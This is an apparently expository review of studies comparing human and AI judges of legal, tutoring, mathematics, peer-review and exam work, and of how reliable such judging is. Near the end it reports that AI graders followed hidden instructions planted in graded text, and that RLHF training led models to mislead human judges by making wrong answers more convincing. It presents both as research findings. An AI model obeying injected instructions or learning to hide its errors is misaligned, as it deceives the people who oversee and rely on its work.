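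The study can't show that the professors' standard was specific to their profession, because it had no group without legal training who might have chosen the same answers. An AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, matched the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. This shows that much of what influenced the majority's choices was visible in the text. It doesn't show whether Llama recognised good law, and a judge that always chose the AI answer over the human one would also have matched the majority in most comparisons between the two.

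An experiment that changed the wording but kept the content fixed would also help here. If the judges stopped agreeing once the answers were equally long, their earlier agreement probably came from a shared preference for length.

### Judges who barely agree

Other panels of experts have agreed much less. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), another blind comparison of human and AI tutors, agreement between raters was low, although the group as a whole preferred the AI tutor.

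In undergraduate physics, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found almost no agreement between five experienced markers on how sixty scripts ranked. Each script was made up of five short essays on topics such as the history of electricity, and some of the scripts were by AI. The markers did not know who had written the scripts. They all used the same guidance and marked out of 100. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, where 1 would mean that they had put the scripts in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated.

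Two markers' marks differed by 6.84 on average, about as much as if they had been drawn at random. The marks had a mean of 66.3 and a standard deviation of 6.1, and two random draws from a bell curve with that spread would differ by about 6.9 on average. The markers agreed on what a typical mark is, but hardly at all on which scripts deserved higher marks.

In the same study, Yeadon and colleagues showed the AI markers example scripts with human marks. Their average error fell to between 3.0 and 5.9 marks, but their agreement with the human ranking stayed near zero. The examples helped the AI markers match the usual range of marks, but not tell better essays from worse ones.

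Averaging would produce a steady ranking only with a great many markers. The study estimates the reliability of a single marker at 0.035, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be zero. At 0.035, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies that about 110 markers would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.8. A very large vote can therefore give a precise score even when any two voters' choices are almost unrelated.

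These results don't refute the law study. The physics markers gave marks, whereas the professors chose between two answers, which many researchers consider easier. The scripts may also have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank reliably. Agreement was much higher on short physics questions, where three markers gave identical marks to 76.7% of 1,151 answers. Those questions were mostly worth one or two marks, and the markers had a reference answer. So agreement on one kind of task is a poor guide to agreement on another, even within the same subject.

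### Defending a choice nobody made

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence of how firmly each holds a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested that firmness with a trick psychologists had earlier used on choices between faces. Fifty online workers read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each. They were then shown their choice and asked to justify it. Four times per person, they were instead shown the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection.

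The workers failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of their swaps. One worker compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker praised the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information".

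These people may still have had preferences. They could not see the two responses side by side when they wrote their justifications, and may have forgotten which one they chose. Some justifications matched the original choice rather than the text on the page. Nine workers who had reported no swaps at the time described the trick in a later questionnaire, so some may have noticed it but kept quiet out of politeness or haste. The workers were also not experts, and a contracts professor would probably notice if the chosen answer were replaced with one that stated the wrong rule. Showing judges the same pair again a week later would test more directly whether their preferences are stable.

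Unstable choices can have little effect on a score because random errors tend to cancel out, unlike a bias that judges share. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random ones hardly changed the ranking when the remaining judgements were moderately noisy.

Wu's experiment casts more doubt on the reasons judges give. Researchers often read judges' comments to find out why one answer won, but people who can fluently defend an answer they rejected may not know why they chose the other. The organisers let the law professors leave comments but asked them to do so sparingly. Longer comments might not have settled whether the professors were responding to the legal content of the answers or to their length.

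## What do other blind comparisons of AI and human work find?

Judges who don't know whether a human or an AI wrote the work have often preferred the AI's in medicine, tutoring and peer review, as they did in law, but in one study of mathematics answers they preferred the human ones. The results are hard to combine because the humans ranged from volunteers on a website to well-paid experts, and the AI systems from an ordinary chatbot to one built for the task.

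Many of these designs date back to a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 health questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum and gave them to ChatGPT. Health professionals compared the replies blind and preferred the chatbot's in 79% of their evaluations. The physicians had been answering strangers for free, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. Later work examined safety more closely. In 2024, a team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had cancer doctors review GPT-4's draft replies to simulated patients. The doctors thought 58% were fit to send without editing, but that about 7% risked severe harm if sent unedited.

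### Tutoring conversations

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* compared whole conversations instead of single answers. The human conversations came from MathDial, a collection in which people with teaching experience, hired online, tutored a language model playing a pupil who had made a mistake in a grade-school word problem. The AI tutor was MWPTutor, a program that runs GPT-4 through a fixed set of teaching steps. It tutored the same simulated pupil on the same problems.

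The researchers then hired 35 raters who reported teaching experience. Five raters saw each of the 210 pairs of conversations and chose the better tutor on four qualities, or called the two equal. The researchers scored each vote for the AI as +1, each vote for the human as −1 and each tie as 0, then added up the five votes on each pair. The average total for empathy was 0.65 out of a possible 5, or 56.5% of the votes for the AI if a tie counts as half a vote. The table converts the other averages the same way. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

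| Quality | AI tutor's share of votes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 56.5% | 0.25 |
| Conciseness | 55.5% | 0.11 |
| Scaffolding | 55.5% | 0.17 |
| Engagement | 52.5% | 0.22 |

The AI's lead was small, though statistically significant on every quality except engagement. The paper's abstract makes the lead sound larger by reporting that 80% of raters preferred the AI tutor more often than the human one on empathy. These findings can both be true if most raters preferred the AI only slightly more often.

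MWPTutor had guardrails to stop it from teaching mistakes. When the researchers tried plain GPT-4o as the tutor on 30 problems, it gave a wrong answer once, and on five other problems it told the pupil the right answer without checking that the pupil agreed. They saw no point in comparing a tutor's softer qualities if it might teach errors, so the main comparison is about manner, with accuracy largely ensured beforehand. A smaller comparison using GPT-4o gave similar results, so the guardrails probably don't explain the AI's lead in manner.

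Raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation, because longer ones took too long to compare. This may have distorted their judgments of conciseness. The full AI conversation was longer in 135 pairs and the human one in 68, yet raters found the AI more concise. The researchers suggest that human tutors may start slowly and speed up after the fifth turn, or that raters may have judged the AI more concise because they liked its other qualities. One rater's judgments of different qualities agreed more than different raters' judgments of the same quality. If liking one quality did affect how raters judged the others, the AI's lead on four qualities is closer to a single finding than to four separate ones.

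The result for engagement varied with whether part of the pupil's work matched a solution that MWPTutor had stored. When it did, the program began from there and won about 64% of the votes. When nothing matched, the program ignored the pupil's work and started again, and its share fell to about 42%. Raters couldn't see the pupil's written solution, so they couldn't tell whether starting again was sensible.

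The human tutors were also weaker than the word "educators" implies. The MathDial tutors typed without a spell-checker, were not paid extra for patience and knew that the pupil was a program that could not become discouraged. The hiring site did not verify the tutors' or raters' teaching experience. The researchers acknowledge most of this and say that a study with real students and teachers would be more conclusive.

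### Answers to mathematics students

Human answers did much better in a study from Bahrain Polytechnic. In *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?*, Alsayyad and Kadhem (2025) took 16 questions that students had asked them in introductory courses. They wrote their own answers and put the same questions to GPT-4o. About 30 people, mostly mathematics lecturers, schoolteachers and graduate students, then chose the better answer to each question, called the two equal or rejected both.

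The human answer won on 12 questions, the AI answer won on one, and the other three ended in some kind of tie. Because there were four options, an answer could win with less than half the votes. The highest share of the vote was 72.4% for a human answer and 50% for an AI answer.

Many respondents wrote that the human answers matched a first-year student's level and addressed what had probably caused the confusion, while the AI's answers were short, abstract and better suited to specialists. Sometimes the AI just stated a definition or a rule. A minority liked the AI's brevity and thought students would find the human answers boring.

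The blinding was weaker than in the law study. Alsayyad and Kadhem labelled their own work "A" and the AI's "B" throughout, so anyone who recognised who wrote one answer knew who wrote them all. They also sent the questionnaire to friends, some of whom may have known their style. And they had an interest in the result, because they wrote the human answers and ran the study.

Even so, the respondents did not simply favour whatever was labelled A. They also compared two course outlines. Half thought the AI's addressed the course's aims better, and 37% thought the human one did. They rated the AI's outline higher for organisation and division of marks, but lower for the logical order of topics. On slides for a lesson about limits, they preferred the human version by 59% to 31%. The two lecturers had spent about twelve hours on those slides, while GPT-4o made revisions in seconds.

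### Peer reviews

A peer review is an expert's critique of a research paper. Authors use it to improve the paper, and journal editors use it to decide whether to publish. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, designed their comparison to favor the human reviewers. They used all 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a draft in full and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told the researchers that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

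Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it received a prompt written for it and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review. The tuned condition is probably closer to what a journal would use, but the matched condition is a fairer comparison. It still wasn't completely fair, because the human reviewers could consult supplementary files and Claude may have been trained on research published after the drafts.

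The main judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company, OpenAI. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and the verdict changed with the order in the other two.

Language models can prefer text by other language models, so such a lopsided result from an AI judge could reflect bias. The researchers therefore asked three former journal editors to judge ten randomly selected pairs each. According to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), the editors did not know that one review in each pair was by an AI. They chose the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgements.

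The editors had not read the papers. They could tell whether a review was specific, thorough and courteous, but often not whether its criticisms were right. GPT-5.5 also judged the reviews without the papers at first. The editors did not repeat their comparison with the full manuscripts, but GPT-5.5 did, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

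A separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts is more useful for judging quality, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preference. A claim counted as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. In the matched condition, AI claims were judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for human claims. That is roughly 0.4 wrong claims per AI review and 1.1 per human review. However, claims that nobody could verify stayed in the totals without counting as errors, so a reviewer could lower the error rate by being vague. The check also doesn't measure whether the correct criticisms were important.

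King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge was merely rewarding that style, a check the law study lacked. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in this test and when only reviews of similar length were compared. This makes content a more likely explanation for GPT-5.5's choices. But the rewriting was a test for bias in AI judges, so it doesn't show what persuaded the three editors.

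*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects objections from several critics that the papers were almost all quantitative, that an AI model produced the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The objection about dimensions is the weakest, since GPT-5.5 and the editors also gave overall verdicts. The one about expertise is more serious because the editors hadn't read the papers either. Erz himself believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers, but objects to the idea that they should therefore replace people.

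King and Worthington say they did not measure whether the papers improved more after an AI review than after a human one, and did not study the collective effects of a switch to AI reviewing. The study also did not test whether AI can help an editor decide what to publish.

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons of peer reviews, both from 2026, that disagree. Human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other study, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were written by humans, and they scored those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher on five of seven criteria. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the first study examined the points that reviewers raised and the second collected ratings from editors, who can be impressed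 by a review that makes fewer points.

### Blind marking of exams and essays

Universities mark most exams without the student's name, so AI answers can be mixed with those of real students. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading invented 33 psychology students and used GPT-4 to write their answers to unsupervised online exams in five modules, without telling the markers. The markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI scripts. On average, they gave the AI scripts marks about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The AI did not outscore the students in a final-year module, where the questions called for more abstract reasoning.

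That test compared AI with undergraduates, a much lower standard than professors or paid reviewers. The marks may also have been noisy, like those of the physics markers in the study by Yeadon and colleagues. But even accurate marks could not have measured what a student knows and can do, as exam marks are supposed to, because the students credited with the AI scripts at Reading did not exist.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half were randomly allowed to use AI. A week later, all the students took a test and wrote another essay on the same topic without AI. Three or four graders with postgraduate degrees marked each essay without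 knowing who had written it or whether AI was allowed, and the researchers averaged their scores with an AI grader's.

Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the first essay than students who were not. Contractor and Reyes then read the chat logs and grouped the AI users by how they had used it. The table shows how many standard deviations each group scored above or below the students without AI.

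| Use of AI in the first session | First essay, AI allowed | Essay a week later, no AI | Test a week later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did the writing | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Some of both | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| AI explained or advised | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |

The blind graders gave much higher marks on the first essay to students who had handed the writing over to AI. A week later that lead had vanished, a fall of 1.64 standard deviations. Students who had used AI for explanations scored hardly any higher for it on the first essay, but they appear to have kept more of what they learned. The graders were not wrong, since their job was to rate an essay and the first essays may well have been better, but their marks are not a measure of the students.

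These comparisons are only suggestive, because students chose how to use AI and most of the differences a week later could be due to chance. Only 9% of the AI users had it do all the writing, which must be about half a dozen people. The size of the effect also depends on the grading. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes used a different grading procedure on nearly the same group of students and found no measurable effect of AI access on the quality of the first essay. In that version, the students who had AI do the writing were ahead by 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the later figure. In both versions, their lead disappeared once they had to write alone.

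### Why the AI wins some comparisons and loses others

The age of the model does not explain the pattern. The tutoring program used GPT-4 and won narrowly, while the newer GPT-4o clearly lost on the mathematics questions.

The humans' effort explains more. The law professors had three minutes per answer, the physicians on Reddit were volunteers, and the online tutors were talking to a program. The Bahrain lecturers, who won, were answering questions from their own classes for their own study. But the rapidPeer reviewers were well paid and had good reason to work hard, and they still lost, so low effort can't be the whole explanation.

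The same AI work can compare well or poorly with human work, depending on how good the human work is. On a set of papers compiled by Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat those of the lowest-rated human reviewer on 73.4% of papers, but those of the top-rated reviewer on only 48.6%. A researcher who used one human review per paper could report a clear win for the AI or roughly a draw, depending on which review they chose.

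In three of the studies, the side that gave fuller answers won. ChatGPT wrote four times as much as the physicians, the AI answers in law seemed more complete to Nyarko, and in Bahrain the lecturers gave the longer explanations. A preference for detail could therefore explain both the AI's wins and the lecturers' win. Peer review is the exception, since the AI still led when the reviews were of similar length.

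The models also received very different instructions. The law study's prompts specified who was asking, the setting and the approximate length of the answer, and Claude received either the reviewers' guidelines or a specially written prompt. GPT-4o received only the mathematics questions, while the lecturers had met the students who asked those questions and knew what beginners usually misunderstand. The respondents' main complaint was that the AI wrote for specialists, which a sentence about the course might have fixed. Alsayyad and Kadhem also suggest this, and they deliberately used plain prompts because most teachers and students use the tool that way.

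One could easily test that explanation by repeating the mathematics comparison with a current model, once with only the questions and once with a note on the students' level and likely confusion. If the AI won only with the note, it would have lost the earlier comparison mainly because it lacked information about the students.

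## Can judges recover an order of quality that is known in advance?

When law professors prefer an AI's answers to a colleague's, nobody can check whether they are right, because the true order of quality is unknown. Researchers can instead create the order themselves. With the question about winter, for example, they could delete the angle of the sunlight from a good answer and see whether judges prefer the complete version. A method of judging that can't rank these answers correctly is unlikely to do better when the order is unknown. Success is less conclusive, because it shows only that judges respond to whatever the researchers changed.

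### Three levels of legal work

Yang and colleagues built JudgmentBench, released in May 2026, on this idea. Its 30 tasks come from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and were written by former lawyers at large firms to resemble real work. One task is to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to draft questions for prospective jurors.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its prompt listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. The researchers set all six to the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and generated 50 versions for each task and level. They wanted the differences to be hard to see. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. Other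 ways of creating the levels had produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers thought such easy pairs would make the comparison trivial.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. From one task to the next, the lawyer alternated between scoring the three answers with Harvey's rubric and making a forced choice in each of the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

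| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with good above intermediate, after pooling | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good, after pooling | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

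Guessing would give about 50% in the first four rows and a rank correlation of about 0. The pairwise choices did much better than that, and the rubrics did only slightly better.

### How 67% becomes 0.908

The correlation was 0.908 even though a third of the individual choices went against the intended order, because Yang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to pool all the lawyers' choices on a task before calculating it. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time.

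With only three levels, a task scores 1 if the pooled order is right and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped. Twenty-four tasks in the right order and six with one such swap would give an average of 0.9.

The lawyers' errors seem to have been close to independent. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected from independent judges with a 66.9% success rate. They usually read different versions of the answers, which probably helped keep their errors independent.

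Pooling also makes the rubrics look worse by comparison. Seventeen independent judgements that are each right 54.2% of the time produce a correct majority only about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore turns a gap of 13 percentage points in the accuracy of single judgements into a gap between near-perfect and near-random rankings. The single-judgement accuracies of 67% and 54% are more relevant to a teacher who will read each answer once, while the correlations matter more to a developer who can collect many votes on every task.

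Adding scorers would not necessarily help the rubrics recover the known order. If a rubric awards an intermediate answer as many points as an excellent one, the two will still tie.

### What were the lawyers responding to?

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who knew no law could have scored almost perfectly, far above the lawyers, by always picking the longer answer. Recovering the order is therefore weak evidence of legal judgement.

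Yang and colleagues then had 12 of the lawyers redo 300 of their earlier comparisons. The excellent answers stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker ones, which had been shorter, to be longer than the excellent ones by about the same amount. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answers would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length. That lead of about 7 points over chance is roughly a third of the original 20-point lead, although the margin of error runs from 6% to 57% of the original lead.

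This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since the extra length may have added useful content. If it did, the rewritten "intermediate" answers were better than their label, and the lawyers were right to switch.

The results by experience also raise doubts about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher level 74% of the time, but those with twenty or more years chose it only 56% of the time. If the levels reflected legal quality, one would expect the most experienced lawyers to choose the higher level at least as often. There were only seven lawyers in that group, so the difference could be due to chance, but perhaps they were less impressed by thoroughness.

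### Did the rubrics get a fair test?

Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to check whether an answer contains what the task requires, not to rank three competent answers by the same model. The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria. The one with two criteria is for a question about which form to file for a contested proxy statement. If all three answers name the right form, that rubric can do little to separate them. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

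In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) reviews legal grading and raises two objections to the comparison. The first is that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. The second is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and Nagl thinks rubrics capture those differences. Yang and colleagues partly addressed the second objection by generating answers that were strong on some qualities and weaker on others. Pairwise choices still recovered the intended order more often, by 58% to 45%, but the only judge in that experiment was GPT-5.4.

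GPT-5.4's rubric scores also give reason to doubt the order itself, since a model told to write an excellent answer may not make fewer mistakes. On average, GPT-5.4 awarded 9.4 points to intermediate answers and 10.3 to excellent ones, but it deducted 1.9 and 3.0 points respectively for invented or irrelevant material. If those deductions were deserved, some "excellent" answers contained more of this material, and a low score was correct. Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so they don't explain the weak human result.

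The test would be more convincing if the researchers had planted specific legal errors. Lawyers who can tell a thorough memo from a thin one may still overlook a wrong filing deadline, and their rankings of memos prompted to differ in quality can't show whether they would.

### The older argument about marking exams

Schools have debated comparison and marking for much longer. In *Let's stop marking exams* (2004), Pollitt proposed comparison as an alternative way to assess students at the end of a course. In *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), he argued that marking is little more than two centuries old and that universities adopted it mainly to cope with rising numbers of graduates. He thinks the older practice of judging work as a whole is closer to what people expect an assessment to capture.

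Marking can also restrict what examiners ask. Jones and Inglis (2015), in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, observe that school mathematics exams consist mostly of short, structured questions, partly because many markers of varied experience have to mark them reliably. To see what would happen without this constraint, they had examiners write a problem-solving exam that didn't have to fit a marking scheme. According to Cambridge Assessment's *The problem solving problem*, the examiners wrote more substantial questions than usual, and 750 Year 10 pupils (aged 14 or 15) took the exam. The researchers assessed the scripts by both marking and comparative judgement, and concluded that comparative judgement was reliable and valid.

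Marks are an imperfect standard for testing comparative judgement. Comparison is supposed to help most with extended problem solving, where markers often disagree, so a mismatch could come from errors in either method. In *Five go marking an exam question*, twelve judges compared 64 scripts that already had conventional marks. The judges were consistent with each other, but their agreement with the marks was "disappointing". The researchers attributed some of the discrepancies to hurried marking during term, and the worst ones to inadequate criteria for the judges. So people making comparisons may also need to be told what to look for, which is part of what a rubric does.

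Another possibility is that comparison works mainly because several people see each script. Benton and Gallacher raise it in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* In JudgmentBench, about 17 lawyers used each method on every task, so the number of judges can't explain the difference between the methods there.

Comparison is harder to use for large exams. In *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, the English exam board AQA answers "probably not", at least in practice. Its English language exam for 16-year-olds produced over a million scripts in 2019. Comparing two scripts may be quicker than marking one, but each script has to appear in many comparisons.

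### Reasons that a student can challenge

A rubric lets a student dispute specific deductions. If a law student loses three points for failing to discuss revocation, she can point to the paragraph where she discussed it. If she learns only that her essay lost 11 of its 20 comparisons, she can't tell what to dispute or improve. Her result could also get worse just because her classmates wrote better essays.

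Nagl bases his case for rubrics partly on German examination law. Examiners must give candidates the essential reasons for a grade and must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. If a candidate makes a substantiated objection, the examiners themselves must reconsider. Nagl acknowledges that the law does not require a rubric or a reason for every point, but a rubric makes it easier to check both the standard and how the examiner applied it.

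Rubrics can also make human graders more consistent. In a German mock exam that Nagl cites, the spread of marks was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one, on a scale up to 18. But a judge using a rubric can still miss a fundamental flaw. In a Polish study, an AI judge that was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors.

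Nagl develops rubric-based graders and warns that this may bias his reading, but he accepts that pairwise comparison has the stronger evidence for ranking. He seems right to treat ranking separately, because someone choosing between two AI tutors needs a ranking, while someone grading students needs reasons they can defend if a student appeals. Judges can also combine the methods by comparing two answers with a rubric in front of them.

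### Can an AI judge replace people?

JudgmentBench took 242 hours of lawyers' time, and using a model as the judge could save much of that. Salinas and colleagues used one when they wanted to rank more AI systems than sixteen professors could assess. They first tested Meta's Llama-4 Maverick against the professors' votes. For each professor, they removed that professor's votes and took the majority choice of the others on every pair. They then counted how often the professor and Llama matched that choice. Llama matched it more often than most of the professors did, and about as often as the best of them.

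This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. A majority evens out individual mistakes, so a professor will sometimes disagree with it through haste alone. The test also leaves out pairs on which the other professors tied or which no other professor judged, because these have no majority to match. These exclusions removed about 14% of the pairs, probably including many of the hardest.

The researchers then had Llama judge 42,652 pairs. It ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. Many of these pairs contained two AI answers, and the validation results don't include a separate agreement rate for such pairs. The professors' votes provide one check, since they also placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above NotebookLM. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and many others in the ranking are more closely matched.

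Llama also had no answer key. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much a key matters. Six AI judges graded answers to twelve exam questions from Taiwan under three conditions. With the full rubric, agreement between the judges was 0.880, on a scale where 1 would make them interchangeable. With only the official answer, agreement was 0.888, so the detailed criteria did not measurably improve it. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7% of full marks.

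Lin also included answer sheets whose rank was known in advance. When the judges had the rubrics, blank sheets always scored zero and the official answers averaged 99%. But an official answer is easy to recognise with a copy to hand, and Lin used no human markers, so the study is better evidence of whether AI judges agree than of whether they are right. Contract law often has no official answer. Nagl cites research in which AI judges without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves.

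### When an AI judge looks better than the experts

Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI judges, all of which recovered the intended order more often when comparing pairs than when using rubrics. On pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the lawyers and 60% for GPT-5.4. Claude may be a better judge of legal work than the lawyers, or it may have a stronger preference for length. The researchers repeated the comparisons with the lengths reversed for lawyers but not for the AI judges, so the results don't distinguish these explanations.

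AI judges can also produce more lopsided win rates than people. In the peer-review study, GPT-5.5 chose the AI's review almost every time, and the human editors did so somewhat less often. This may be because AI judges are more consistent. A judge that consistently applies a slight preference for one style will choose it every time, while people with the same slight preference will often choose the other style. A higher win rate from an AI judge therefore doesn't necessarily mean a wider gap in quality.

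Such judges have other weaknesses that a high agreement rate can hide. They may favour whichever answer comes first, and they can follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. In one study that Nagl cites, hidden instructions succeeded 57% of the time on average against rubric-based AI graders, which is a problem if students know that a model will mark their work.

Shuffling the items usually makes averaged verdicts safe for finding the best item, but not for comparing groups, which Li and Ding warn about. Suppose an AI judge has a 73% chance of accepting each of one tutor's answers. Half of a second tutor's answers are excellent, with a 95% chance of acceptance, and half are weak, with a 27% chance. The two tutors have the same average quality on the logarithmic scale that Li and Ding use, but the second tutor's acceptance rate is only 61%. The difference in acceptance rates is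 useful to a school that wants to know how many answers are acceptable, but it doesn't show a difference in average quality. Li and Ding recommend fitting a statistical model of the judge's verdicts instead of averaging them.

### Inheriting the experts' blind spots

Even among perfectly consistent AI judges, validation against preferences alone would favor those that side with the majority when a minority has a good argument. In a study of Thai bar-exam essays that Nagl describes, three examiners disagreed on points the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores in line or nearly in line with the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible.

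The same problem arises when the majority is wrong. If professors tend to overlook mistakes in long, fluent answers, an AI judge that overlooks the same mistakes will match their votes and pass the validation. A judge that catches the mistakes will disagree with the professors and look less reliable, so researchers choosing between the two would pick the worse one and use it on thousands of new answers.

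## Do people prefer the correct answer?

Researchers can measure how often judges overlook mistakes only by checking the answers separately from the vote, which the law study did not do. In studies that did, people usually favoured correct answers when they could recognise them. But they also accepted about 30% to 70% of wrong answers, depending on the task and how persuasive the answers were.

### The early evidence, from 2023 and 2024

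The best-known early result comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 of its questions to ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Current models write far better code, so that figure is out of date, but the way people judged the answers is still of interest.

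Twelve programmers, most of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each, and could search the web and run the code. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong.

Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong, so if the programmers had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. The actual 77% differs from that by roughly three choices, which is weak evidence that they preferred errors. A more informative measure is how often they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer over the human one. If the 56 comparisons were spread evenly over the eight questions, about 35 included a wrong ChatGPT answer, and the programmers chose it in about 15 of those, or 43%.

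That is close to the 39% of wrong answers that the programmers failed to recognise when they rated correctness separately. Ten of the twelve named correctness as the main reason for their preferences, but they could judge by it only when they noticed the mistake. Seven said ChatGPT's logical, thorough explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. The programmers also guessed correctly which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, so some may have checked it more closely than a truly blind judge would.

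In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the assertive answers and overlooked more errors in them. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

This matters more when developers use the preferences to improve a model. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers build a second program, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. If people miss some errors, this training can raise the model's score by making its errors harder to see.

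In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge small models' answers before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, read a question about a long passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They also saw which answer the model chose and its argument for that choice. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

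| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages: a prediction of whether people would accept the argument | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages: a prediction of people's votes between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave hardly any more correct answers after training than before. In the setting in the top row, judges assessed the trained model's answers incorrectly 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They judged one answer at a time, so the result measures whether people can detect errors, not which of two answers they prefer. But a judge who believes a wrong answer has no reason to mark it down in a comparison.

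### A fault in the training experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right, and the trained model had little else to learn.

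Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. With these changes, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgements, so nobody knows how many of the remaining errors people would have caught.

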